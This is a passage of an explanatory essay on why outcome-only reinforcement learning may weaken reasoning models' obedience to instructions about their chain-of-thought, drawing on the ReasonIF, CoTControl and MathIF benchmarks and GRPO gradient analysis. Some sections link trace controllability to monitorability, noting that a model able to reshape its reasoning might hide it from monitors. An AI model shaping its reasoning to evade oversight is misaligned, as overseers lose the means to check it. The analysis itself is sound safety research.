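# Why outcome-only reinforcement learning might weaken a model's obedience to instructions about its reasoning text

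## Instructions about reasoning text, and how often models obey them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Users can specify the form of both, but most models follow instructions about the answer fairly well and instructions about the working badly. In an example from *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the sum of 10 and 5, and told it to use fewer than five words when reasoning. Its working began "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words", which breaks the limit at the word "me", though the model still gave the right answer, 15.

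The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. Special markers show where the trace begins and ends, and everything after the closing marker is the answer. A trace instruction is a request about how the trace should read, such as "reason only in French". Trace compliance is the share of traces that satisfy their instruction. Answer compliance is the share of answers that satisfy the same kind of instruction when the user applies it to the answer. Trace controllability is the model's underlying ability to shape its trace on request. Trace compliance only estimates this ability, because a model might have it even when a plain instruction fails to bring it out.

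### How a reasoning model is made

Developers build a reasoning model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document but does not consistently answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses token by token. The model learns from these examples to act as an assistant who does what the user asks. The examples can include reasoning traces as well as answers.

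Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes many responses to a problem, each one a complete rollout of trace and answer. A scoring rule gives every rollout a reward, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of the better rollouts more likely and those of the worse ones less likely. On mathematics and code, the rule can simply check whether the final number matches the answer key or the program passes its tests. Training is outcome-only when the reward depends on the final result and not on the content of the trace. Such training still changes how the model writes its traces, because trace tokens are part of the rollout. An outcome-only rule would have given DeepSeek-R1 the full reward for its answer of 15.

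Reinforcement learning contributes a good deal to long reasoning traces. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and that in training they learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. The review of earlier work in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) similarly describes backtracking and self-correction in the traces of DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-k1.5 and Qwen3. It also cites a finding that some of the core abilities already exist after pretraining, but that models need substantial reinforcement learning to show them reliably. Developers also mix and repeat training stages, so a finished model seldom reflects the effects of reinforcement learning alone.

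### Three types of trace instruction

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) sorts instructions about reasoning text into three types, taken from the paper that introduced the CoTControl test suite. Suppression instructions require the model to leave something out, such as a given word or all first-person expressions. Addition instructions require it to add something, such as a marker at the start of each sentence. Style instructions require it to change the form of the text, such as by writing in Spanish, in capitals, or in leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits that look like them.

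The types seem to reflect real differences between models. Van Deventer and colleagues scored twelve models on eight such tasks. Models that did well on one addition or style task tended to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.61. Scores on the two suppression tasks were also correlated (0.74), but the average correlation between suppression tasks and all the others was −0.29. The sample is small and these figures only describe it, but they are reason enough to be wary of a single average over all trace instructions.

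### The ReasonIF benchmark

ReasonIF contains 300 items, each of which pairs a question with one of six instructions. Kwon and colleagues drew the questions from five existing sets: GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), ARC-Challenge (school science), AMC and AIME (American mathematics competitions), and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). The table lists each instruction and its type. The types follow Kei Nishimura-Gasparian, who sorted the instructions for fine-tuning experiments that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published in April 2026.

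| Instruction | What the trace must do | Type | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Use only a named language, one of seven | Style | 52 |
| Word limit | Stay under a set number of words | Suppression | 53 |
| Disclaimer | End with an exact phrase | Addition | 49 |
| JSON | Sit inside JSON, a structured data format | Style | 47 |
| Capitals | Use English capitals only | Style | 43 |
| No commas | Contain no commas | Suppression | 56 |

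A program checks every output, so nobody has to judge whether the text complies. String matching and pattern rules suffice for five of the instructions, and a language-identification tool handles the requests for a language. Each item scores 1 or 0, and compliance is the plain average

$$\text{IFS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i, \hat{y}_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the instruction, $\hat{y}_i$ the model's output and $g$ the checker.

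Kwon and colleagues gave the models each item in two forms. In the first, the model had to apply a formatting rule to its reasoning, and the checker tested the reasoning trace. In the second, the model had to write out its reasoning between tags inside the answer and apply the rule there, and the checker tested the answer. Both forms used the same question and rule, and in both the model had to control the format of an explanation of how to solve the problem. This makes the comparison much fairer than one between a long trace and a one-line answer.

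Across six open-weight models with 14 billion to 671 billion parameters, compliance averaged 15.6% in the reasoning traces and 57.3% in the answers. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had the highest answer compliance, 78.7%, but its trace compliance was only 25.0%. With 300 items, the standard error on such scores is two to three percentage points, so sampling noise cannot explain the gap. All six models had this gap on all five sources of questions, though its size varied. For Qwen3-235B, it was 69.8 points on the grade-school arithmetic and 26.2 on AIME.

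No model wrote its reasoning in JSON or in capital letters when asked to, though GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, obeyed the JSON request in 75% of its answers. When asked to reason in a particular language, every model complied more than 27% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 complied 100% of the time.

The 27% is weaker evidence of obedience than it seems. English was the requested language in 14 of the 52 language items, so a model that ignored the instruction and always reasoned in English would score 26.9%. Models can also meet the word limit by accident. Kwon and colleagues set it at the 20th percentile of the word counts that GPT-OSS-120B produces without any instruction, so that model would pass about one time in five without trying. Their main text describes a separate limit for each model, but according to the appendix, the benchmark uses the GPT-OSS-120B limit because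 that model typically writes the shortest traces. Accidental passes should therefore be rarer for the other five models. Together, accidental passes on the language and word-limit items could give a model that ignored every instruction roughly 8 points of overall score, about half the 15.6% average.

Accidental passes also raise the answer score, and the word limit may raise it more than the trace score, since the explanation in an answer is usually shorter than a trace. But the word limit applies to only 53 of the 300 items. Even if every answer met it by accident and no trace did, it would explain less than 18 points of the nearly 42-point difference.

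Kwon and colleagues tested whether models break rules about their reasoning because they cannot tell which part of their output "reasoning" refers to, and so apply the rules in the wrong place. They gave three models a prompt that named the markers around the trace, and trace compliance did not change significantly.

### The CoTControl suite

Kwon and colleagues left out closed models because, as of October 2025, the interfaces of the models they had in mind did not return the traces. The second test, CoTControl, covers some closed models. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues introduced it in 2026, and several developers and researchers have since described or used it. It contains more than 13,000 tasks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card, published in March 2026. Each task combines a problem from an established benchmark with one trace instruction, such as avoiding certain keywords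 related to the problem, writing only in lowercase, or adding a given word to the end of each sentence. The problems include science and general-knowledge questions, calls to software functions, and repairs to real code. OpenAI counts eight types of instruction in its later Astra card. One example tells the model to alternate capital and small letters throughout the trace, and another tells it to think about anything except the question.

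The difference between compliance in the trace and in the answer is wider here than in ReasonIF. *abhayesian's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, reports Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, followed 2.7% of instructions about the trace and 61.9% of instructions about the output. Nishimura-Gasparian ran 900 of the question-answering tasks on four open-weight models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families, scoring forbidden words slightly more leniently. Average trace compliance was 2.9%, and a small amount of fine-tuning raised it to 8.8%.

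Trace length strongly affects the percentages from this suite. OpenAI reports them as a function of length because longer traces are harder to control. For example, Nishimura-Gasparian quotes an overall score of 15.4% for GPT-5.2, while OpenAI reports 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on traces 10,000 characters long. Scores for different models therefore can't be compared when they were measured at different trace lengths.

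Low trace compliance is no longer universal among reasoning models, which shows that it is not inevitable. Van Deventer and colleagues tested models on eight tasks drawn from both suites. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, averaged 50.0%, compared with 7.8% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for OLMo-3.1-32B. GPT-6 Astra obeyed CoTControl's instructions in 60.9% of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores cover only the trace, so they do not show how much the gap between compliance in the trace and in the answer has narrowed.

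### A gap and a fall

The claim that finished models obey instructions less often in the trace than in the answer is easily confused with the claim that reinforcement learning lowers trace compliance. Let $T$ be a model's trace compliance and $A$ its answer compliance. The first claim is about the gap, $A - T$, which anyone can measure on a released model whose traces are visible. The second is about the fall, $T_{\text{before}} - T_{\text{after}}$, and measuring it requires the same model at two points in its training.

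Three hypothetical models illustrate the difference between a gap in compliance between traces and answers and a fall in trace compliance during reinforcement learning. The first leaves supervised fine-tuning with 15% compliance in traces and 55% in answers, and reinforcement learning changes neither. The second starts at 50% and 55% and ends at 15% and 55%. Both finish with a gap of 40 points, but trace compliance has fallen only in the second, by 35 points, so testing only the finished models could not reveal the difference. In the third, compliance falls from 50% in traces and 55% in answers to 15% and 20%. Trace compliance has again fallen by 35 points, but the gap has stayed at 5, and the natural reading would be that the model had become worse at following instructions of every sort.

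Two separate test suites have measured the gap in models from several developers, and the ReasonIF comparison holds the question and the rule constant. Far less public evidence shows a fall in compliance. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the poor scores "may be attributed to" large-scale reinforcement learning with little attention to traces, but they tested finished models, and their main results would look the same if trace compliance had been low all along. Measuring a fall properly would also require accounting for trace length. If reinforcement learning makes traces longer, and longer traces are harder to control, compliance can drop without any change in how well the model follows instructions at a given length.

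Other research examines whether thinking first helps a model's final *answer* follow instructions. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) keeps a model's weights and tasks fixed, switches its thinking mode on and off, and compares how well the final answers meet their constraints. It also analyzes the reasoning traces, but only for whether they engage with the constraints, not whether they satisfy them. Its results therefore concern answer compliance and are not evidence for a gap or a fall in the sense above.

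### Why it matters, and four explanations

Users benefit when a model's reasoning trace follows instructions, because they may want to read it in their own language, limit its length, or have software check its format. People who monitor models for misbehaviour have reason to prefer a model that cannot reshape its trace on request, because it may also be unable to hide its reasoning. OpenAI calls low controllability desirable for this reason.

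It is unclear how much low controllability makes a model's reasoning text more candid. Van Deventer and colleagues compared compliance with monitorability, meaning how well a second model can infer facts about a model's behaviour from its trace. On physics questions where the monitor had to identify the theorems used, models that were better at following addition and style instructions had traces that were easier to monitor (correlations from 0.29 to 0.74), while better compliance with suppression instructions went with traces that were harder to monitor (−0.37 and −0.55). Other tests gave weaker or different patterns, and none of them involved a model that was deliberately evading its monitor. If any type of control is a warning sign, suppression seems the most likely one, but this is more a guess than a finding because it rests on only twelve models.

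Four explanations are worth testing for why models obey instructions so much less in their reasoning traces than in their answers. First, outcome-only training never scores the wording of the trace, so nothing in that training keeps trace compliance up. Second, instruction following may fade over a long run of mathematics and code problems that seldom call for it, because the model gets little rehearsal (continued practice of an old skill while learning a new one). Third, models may have learned to obey in the register, or style of writing, of replies to a user and never carried this over to the note-taking register of traces. Fourth, a long trace puts more and more text between the instruction and what the model is currently writing, and gives the model more chances to break the instruction.

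All four explanations can be partly true, but not all of them require trace compliance to have fallen. If instruction following fades from lack of rehearsal, trace compliance must once have been higher than it is now. A difference in register could leave a wide gap even in a model whose trace compliance was never high.

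## First explanation: the reward never reads the reasoning text

The first explanation for low trace compliance is that outcome-only training does not reward a model for following instructions about its reasoning trace. This explanation's predictions depend on the details of the training, and on its own it predicts less than it seems to.

### What an update does to trace tokens

Let $x$ be the prompt, $z$ the trace, $a$ the answer and $\pi_\theta$ the model, with parameters $\theta$. Outcome-only training tries to raise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,a)]$, where the model samples both $z$ and $a$. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

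$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R(x,a)-b\big)\Big(\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t}) + \sum_s \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_s \mid x, z, a_{<s})\Big)\Big].$$

The baseline $b$ is a typical reward for the prompt. Subtracting it makes the estimate less noisy and leaves its average unchanged.

Outcome-only training changes traces it never scores because of the first sum, which has a term for every trace token. All these terms have the same multiplier, $R-b$, which depends only on the answer. When the answer is right, training therefore reinforces the whole trace, including any breach of the instruction.

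DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a widely used version of this update, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes 16 responses to each question, and the algorithm gives response $i$ an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})},$$

which then multiplies the update for every token in that response. Suppose a prompt asks for a trace in capital letters, and 10 of the 16 answers are right. The right responses each get an advantage of 0.77 and the wrong ones −1.29. A lowercase trace that ends in the right answer becomes more likely, and a trace in perfect capitals that ends in a wrong answer becomes less likely. If all 16 answers are right, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect, however many traces broke the rule.

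### When compliance would change

Whether these updates change compliance depends on how compliance correlates with correctness in the training data. If compliance doesn't affect correctness, the updates for and against it cancel out on average. If compliance makes correct answers less likely, training reduces compliance as a side effect of raising accuracy. If the training prompts contain no instructions about the reasoning text, any change in compliance must generalise from what the model learns on those prompts.

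A toy model shows how this works when the instructions are present. Suppose every training prompt carries the same trace instruction, and the model obeys it with probability $p$, which a single logit $\ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ sets. Let $R_1$ be the mean reward when the model complies and $R_0$ the mean reward when it does not. The expected reward is $pR_1 + (1-p)R_0$, and $p$ changes with $\ell$ at the rate $p(1-p)$. An update with step size $\eta$ therefore changes the logit on average by

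$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\ell] = \eta\, p(1-p)(R_1 - R_0).$$

With equal rewards, the expected change is zero and only sampling noise remains, so compliant responses do a little better in one batch and a little worse in the next. Suppose that $p$ starts at 0.60, the step size is 1 and about two-thirds of the answers are right. With 512 responses per update, the batch size that DeepSeek-AI used, the noise typically shifts the logit by about 0.1 over 100 updates, which moves $p$ by two or three percentage points in either direction. With only 8 responses per update, the shift would be about 0.8, enough to take $p$ to 0.40 or 0.77.

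If compliance slightly lowers accuracy, with $R_1 = 0.65$ and $R_0 = 0.70$, the first update lowers the logit by only 0.012 on average. After 100 updates, though, this five-point difference has roughly halved compliance, with $p$ falling from 0.60 to about 0.31. With GRPO, $p$ would fall faster and end near 0.15, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is about 0.47 here. The step size is arbitrary, so these figures can't be used to estimate how long a fall would take in a real model, but they show that the effect of a small loss in accuracy accumulates when nothing opposes it.

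Many developers add something that could oppose it, a penalty for departing from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. In the toy model the expected change becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\ell] = \eta\, p(1-p)\big[(R_1 - R_0) - \beta(\ell - \ell_0)\big],$$

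where $\ell_0$ is the starting logit. When the rewards are equal, the penalty pulls compliance back to where it began after any random drift. When compliance has a cost, $p$ stops falling at $\ell = \ell_0 + (R_1-R_0)/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ it would settle at about 0.48 instead of continuing towards zero.

The penalty is often much weaker than that. DeepSeek-AI set $\beta$ to 0.001, which in the toy model would let $p$ fall almost to zero before the two forces balanced. It also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, so the penalty no longer applied to earlier changes. The company explains that long training can take a model far from its starting point and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability.

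### Training without trace instructions

Much reinforcement learning probably involves few trace instructions or none. DeepSeek-AI lists the prompts behind DeepSeek-R1 as mathematics problems, programming tasks, multiple-choice science questions, logic puzzles and general requests. The only trace instruction it describes is a template that tells the model to put its reasoning between markers. If one prompt in a hundred included a trace instruction, the average change per update in the toy model would be a hundred times smaller, and after 100 updates $p$ would still round to 0.60.

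Compliance can still change, because the same parameters produce the response to every prompt. Let $\ell(x')$ be the log-odds that the model obeys a trace instruction in some prompt $x'$ that it never saw in training. A small parameter change $\Delta\theta$, learned from ordinary problems, shifts these log-odds by approximately

$$\Delta\ell(x') \approx \nabla_\theta\,\ell(x') \cdot \Delta\theta.$$

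The result is negative if the changes that help the model solve ordinary problems also make it less likely to obey, and positive if they make it more likely to obey. The reward for the ordinary problems does not determine which happens. A penalty for departing from the reference model protects obedience only indirectly, because training applies it to responses to the training prompts, not to responses to $x'$.

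There is good evidence that outcome rewards build new writing habits. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for correct answers and for putting the reasoning between the right markers. During training, the frequency of words such as "wait", "however" and "verify" rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. The rewards did not target these words, which presumably spread because traces that contained them more often ended in right answers.

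Such habits could easily get in the way of a trace instruction. A model that relies on "wait" when it catches a mistake may find it harder to avoid that word on request, and training may also make more traces open with the same few stock phrases. But this is a guess about how the habits generalise. A model might equally learn to check its work more carefully, notice that it had broken a rule and start to comply. We can't tell from DeepSeek-AI's word counts which of these happens.

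### What outcome rewards do to the content of traces

If the reward does not depend on the trace, it should leave other useful properties of the trace unprotected too. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tested two such properties in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026). They did not test trace instructions, so their results bear on the mechanism but not directly on compliance.

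The first property, causal importance, is how much the model's answer depends on its trace. The researchers cut a trace of $T$ tokens after the first $k$, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability $p_k$ of the answer it had originally given. They compared this with $p_T$, the probability after the full trace, and averaged the difference over all the cuts:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big).$$

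JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. A score near zero means the model was about as likely to give its answer before writing the trace as after.

The other property, sufficiency, is whether the trace alone points to a definite answer. The researchers deleted the answer from the trace and asked a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to work out the answer twice, once from the trace alone and once from the trace and the question. A trace scored 1 if the two results matched and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a trace can pass without containing every step.

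Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruction-following model that had not been trained as a reasoning model, on each of 40 tasks from a collection of automatically checked puzzles and exercises. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1. When a task required a series of changes to a matrix, for example, accuracy could improve while the trace shrank to a vague plan without intermediate results. One model trained on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, ended up writing only "reasoning process here" as its trace, which was placeholder text copied from the prompt.

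Since the model seemed to solve many of these tasks without its trace, Yu and colleagues trained more copies to answer directly. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the copies that answered directly were about 5 points more accurate on average than the copies trained to reason. On tasks where at least one score had ended high, the copies trained to reason were 18 points more accurate.

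Both scores fell on some tasks but tended to rise on those where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They also rose on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, where accuracy went from 0.11 to 0.56, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Outcome rewards can evidently improve a trace when better traces produce better answers. Large reasoning models that work on difficult mathematics are probably closer to this case than to the small puzzles.

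These results help predict when following an instruction about the trace might lower accuracy. When the answer hardly depends on the trace, the model could write it in Spanish, in capitals or not at all, and accuracy would barely change. $R_1$ and $R_0$ would then be almost equal, and compliance would drift without a consistent direction. Following the instruction could lower accuracy when the answer does depend on the trace, but it doesn't have to, since a calculation may be essential to the answer and still work just as well in capital letters.

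Yu and colleagues also found two ways to prevent the decline. One was to fine-tune the model on reasoning traces from a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, before applying the same outcome-only training. They tested this on eight tasks where both scores had been close to zero. Without fine-tuning, sufficiency fell from about 0.2 to below 0.1. After fine-tuning on 64 traces, it reached about 0.65, and after 512 traces, about 0.75. The scores kept rising during the outcome-only stage, so this training does not necessarily undo what the model learned from supervised fine-tuning. Final accuracy was also higher, at between 0.5 and 0.63 with the larger sets of traces, compared with about 0.3 without fine-tuning.

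The other remedy was to add causal importance or sufficiency to the reward. Training on either score generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed about the same. The traces from these runs contained more concrete steps and calculations than those from the fine-tuned model, but their vocabulary, which neither reward measured, was poorer. This is a small illustration of the first explanation, since the properties in the reward improved and one outside it did not.

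### When the reward does depend on the trace

If compliance is low because nothing rewards it, adding a reward should raise it. In the toy model, a bonus of 0.10 for complying changes the difference between $R_1$ and $R_0$ from −0.05 to +0.05. After 100 updates, $p$ rises from 0.60 to about 0.80 instead of falling to 0.31. Two real training methods come close to this test.

One is the training of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had tended to mix English and Chinese in its traces, which made them hard to read. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI therefore added a language-consistency reward,

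$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of trace words in the target language}}{\text{number of trace words}},$$

directly to the rest of the reward. A correct answer was worth 1, so a trace with half its words in the wrong language lost half as much as a wrong answer would have cost.

The company then tested this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Language consistency gradually worsened during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. The two runs had comparable scores on a mathematics benchmark, and the run with the reward did slightly worse on coding. Because the comparison varied only the reward, this is strong evidence that a property of the reasoning text can decay during reinforcement learning and that a reward can stop the decay. It is weaker evidence about compliance, because language consistency was a default habit and not obedience to a user's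 request.

DeepSeek-R1 is also the model that followed every ReasonIF instruction about the language of its reasoning, but none about JSON or capital letters. The language reward may explain this contrast, but that is an inference. DeepSeek-AI did not test whether the reward improved obedience to instructions about language, and Kwon and colleagues tested only the finished model.

This inference calls for caution because DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used only Chinese and English questions, and the target language was apparently the language of the question. ReasonIF's questions are in English, but in 32 of its language items the requested language is French, Arabic, Russian, Spanish or Hindi. A model that had learned only to match the language of the question would have failed all of these. The reward may have trained DeepSeek-R1 to keep to one language throughout a trace, but something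 else must have led it to choose the language that the user requested.

The language reward is a plausible cause of the perfect score, but supervised fine-tuning could also have contributed. DeepSeek-AI had another model translate the early example traces into the language of the question, and it later removed traces with mixed languages from a set of about 600,000 reasoning examples. The contrast between instructions also isn't unique to DeepSeek-R1. The other five models failed the JSON and capitals items too, so writing in a requested language may be easier for reasoning models than writing in an unusual format.

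Length control gives a more direct test, because the training prompts contain an explicit request about the reasoning. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added "Think for $n$ tokens" to mathematics problems, with $n$ drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the reward

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}] - 0.0003\,|n - n_y|,$$

where $n_y$ is the length of the output. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens cost 0.3, or almost a third of the value of a correct answer.

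After 700 training steps, average output lengths on mathematics were within about 3% of the target. This somewhat understates the error, because outputs that are too long cancel out others that are too short. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancelling, was about 18%. The average error was about 21% on science and law-school admission questions and 41% on a general-knowledge test, neither of which was in the training data. Longer training cut the 21% error to 11%. Obedience therefore carried over imperfectly to new subjects.

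The starting model had already been trained with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems, without length instructions. Aggarwal and Welleck then used more reinforcement learning on those problems to teach it to follow instructions about the length of its reasoning. So neither reinforcement learning nor long training on mathematics prevents a model from learning to control its reasoning text, as long as the reward covers the request. Accuracy was about 1% lower than in a version trained without length instructions, and a variant that treated the requested length as a maximum showed no loss.

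Developers have also applied the method to a larger model, the Korean reasoning model HyperCLOVA X THINK. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), they first trained the model with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, then for about 400 steps with the same two kinds of length reward. The prompts set maximum lengths from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

Length is an unusual trace instruction, however, because a model can meet a length target without controlling any particular word, and the reward in L1 counts the tokens of the whole output, including the answer. Aggarwal and Welleck did not test whether L1 also became better at avoiding commas or writing in capitals. Their results show that training with a reward can make a model obey one trace instruction, but not that this obedience extends to trace instructions in general.

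### Why indifference is not enough

If the reward does not depend on compliance, compliance should drift randomly, rising in some models and falling in others, rather than decline steadily. A strong penalty for departing from the reference model would suppress even that drift. If trace compliance falls consistently during reinforcement learning, something must be pushing it down. The gradual loss of language consistency in DeepSeek-AI's test also looks more like the result of a push than random drift, although it is only one comparison.

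Noise alone can slightly lower average compliance, because a single wrong word is enough to break many trace instructions. Suppose a trace has 1,000 words and each word obeys the instruction with probability 0.9995. The whole trace then complies 61% of the time. Lowering the logit for each word by 1 reduces compliance to 26%, while raising it by 1 increases compliance only to 83%, so the average of the two is 54%. Still, compliance would rise in half of such models, so this asymmetry could not explain a fall in nearly all of them.

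A loss of accuracy is a better candidate, but there is little evidence for one. The language reward slightly lowered coding scores, and exact length control lowered mathematics scores by about 1%. When Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to follow trace instructions, compliance rose from 11% to 27% and accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. They attribute the loss to differences between the training data and the test questions. These comparisons all involve different training runs, so none measures $R_1 - R_0$, which requires comparing a single model's accuracy with and without compliance on the same prompts.

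However, Kwon and colleagues also found that, across the five sources of questions, trace compliance was higher where accuracy was higher, with an average correlation of 0.78 over the six models. This correlation compares easy sets of questions with hard ones, so it does not show that compliance helps a model to answer correctly. Models may comply less on hard questions for reasons unrelated to whether compliance lowers accuracy.

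Habits a model learns on ordinary problems could generalise and make it less likely to follow trace instructions, even if following them did not reduce its reward. For this to happen, those habits would have to conflict with trace instructions more often than they help the model follow them. Conflict seems likely when an instruction bans commas or a particular word, and less likely when it asks the model to end the trace with a set phrase. If this is the cause, compliance should fall more for instructions that conflict more with the new habits.

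This explanation has more difficulty accounting for the gap in obedience between traces and answers. The same parameters produce both, so we might expect damage to obedience in the trace to spread to the answer. A model can learn to behave differently before and after the marker that closes the trace, because it conditions on that marker, but this shows only that a gap is possible.

Outcome-only training on mathematics also leaves most of the answer unscored, because the reward depends only on the final number and not on the explanation around it. ReasonIF tests answer compliance on this kind of explanation, and models still obeyed far more often there than in the trace. If a lack of reward were the whole cause, compliance should have fallen in both. Something else must have kept it higher in the answer, perhaps other stages of training that reward models for obeying instructions there.

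## Second explanation: instruction following fades when it is not rehearsed

Catastrophic forgetting, which researchers have studied since the 1980s, is the loss of an earlier skill while a neural network learns a new one. Unlike random drift, it could explain a fall in compliance across nearly all models. During supervised fine-tuning, a model would learn to follow instructions about its reasoning text. It would then gradually lose that skill over a long run of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code problems that seldom contain such instructions.

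### How a network forgets

Suppose supervised fine-tuning includes examples of obedience, and let $L_{\text{old}}$ be the model's loss on them (a measure of how badly it predicts them). Training lowers this loss until the parameters reach some value $\theta_0$. If training has nearly converged, $L_{\text{old}}$ is almost flat at $\theta_0$, and a later change $\Delta\theta$ raises it by approximately

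$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0+\Delta\theta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\, \Delta\theta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. At a minimum this quantity is never negative, so a small change in any direction either leaves the skill alone or harms it. Reinforcement learning on mathematics picks the changes that earn more reward on mathematics. If no training prompt tests obedience, the harm never affects the reward, and no later update repairs it.

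Even undirected drift therefore tends to cause forgetting, because a model that has learned a skill about as well as its examples allow has little room to improve by accident and plenty of room to get worse. The harm grows with the square of the distance the model drifts, so a change ten times as large in the same direction does about a hundred times the damage, as long as the approximation holds. A short training run may show almost no forgetting even if a much longer one would show a lot.

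### Rehearsal

The standard remedy is to keep practising the old skill. The developer mixes some of the earlier data or the earlier objective into the new training, so that the model maximises

$$J_{\text{new}}(\theta) - \gamma L_{\text{old}}(\theta),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the old skill. The second term pulls the parameters back with a force of about $\gamma H \Delta\theta$, which gets stronger as the damage grows. A well-known early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022. During reinforcement learning on human preferences, the company mixed in updates on pretraining text to limit losses on standard language benchmarks.

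A little rehearsal can prevent most forgetting. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method in which a model learns a series of tasks while also practising on its own earlier outputs. Without replay, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters lost 13.9 points on the earlier tasks. It lost 2.3 points with a 1% replay budget and 0.7 points with a 10% budget. This was supervised training, but if reinforcement learning behaves similarly, mixing a few instructions about the reasoning text into the mathematics problems might also prevent most of the forgetting.

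### Instruction following before and after reasoning training

The strongest case for this explanation comes from MathIF, a benchmark that Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. It contains 420 mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises to competition questions, each with one, two or three instructions that a program can check. The 15 basic instructions concern length, wording, format, and required openings or endings. The main score is the share of responses that follow all their instructions, and the best of the 23 reasoning models tested, Qwen3-14B, scored 50.7%.

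MathIF's instructions refer to "your answer" or "your entire response", and Fu and colleagues do not state whether they removed the traces before scoring. The benchmark can therefore show whether reasoning training weakens instruction following in general, but not whether it weakens obedience in the trace.

Fu and colleagues first compared three released reasoning models with the instruction-following models that developers had made them from. They used IFEval, an older and more general test of checkable instructions. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 90.4%, and the reasoning model that DeepSeek-AI made from it scored 78.7%. The other two reasoning models were made from Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters. One scored 58.0%, down from 81.0%, and the other scored 57.1%, down from 80.0%.

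Thinking before answering could cause some of this loss even if the models lost no skill. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models, including some that reason only because the prompt tells them to, and found that explicit reasoning can significantly lower instruction-following accuracy. But the effect of thinking alone seems too small to explain the whole loss. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, switching on the thinking mode lowered the IFEval scores of five Qwen3 models by only 0.6 to 3.5 points and did not lower the scores of four Hunyuan models from Tencent. The training probably caused most of the loss in the three released models.

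But that training was supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, not reinforcement learning. To compare the two, Fu and colleagues trained four small Qwen2.5 models themselves. For the supervised stage they used about 18,000 traces from QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, and for reinforcement learning they used GRPO with rewards for correct answers. The table gives the percentage of MathIF responses that followed all their instructions.

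| Starting model | Before training | Supervised only | Supervised, then reinforcement | Reinforcement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 | 8.1 | 8.6 | 7.9 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the scores by 3.3 points on average, and reinforcement learning alone lowered them by 2.2. Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, the order that matters most here, never changed a score by more than 3 of the 420 items. This is weak evidence against forgetting because the models already obeyed so rarely. Some responses satisfy their instructions by accident, so a score of 8% may have little room to fall. Only the declines of Qwen2.5-7B clearly exceed sampling noise.

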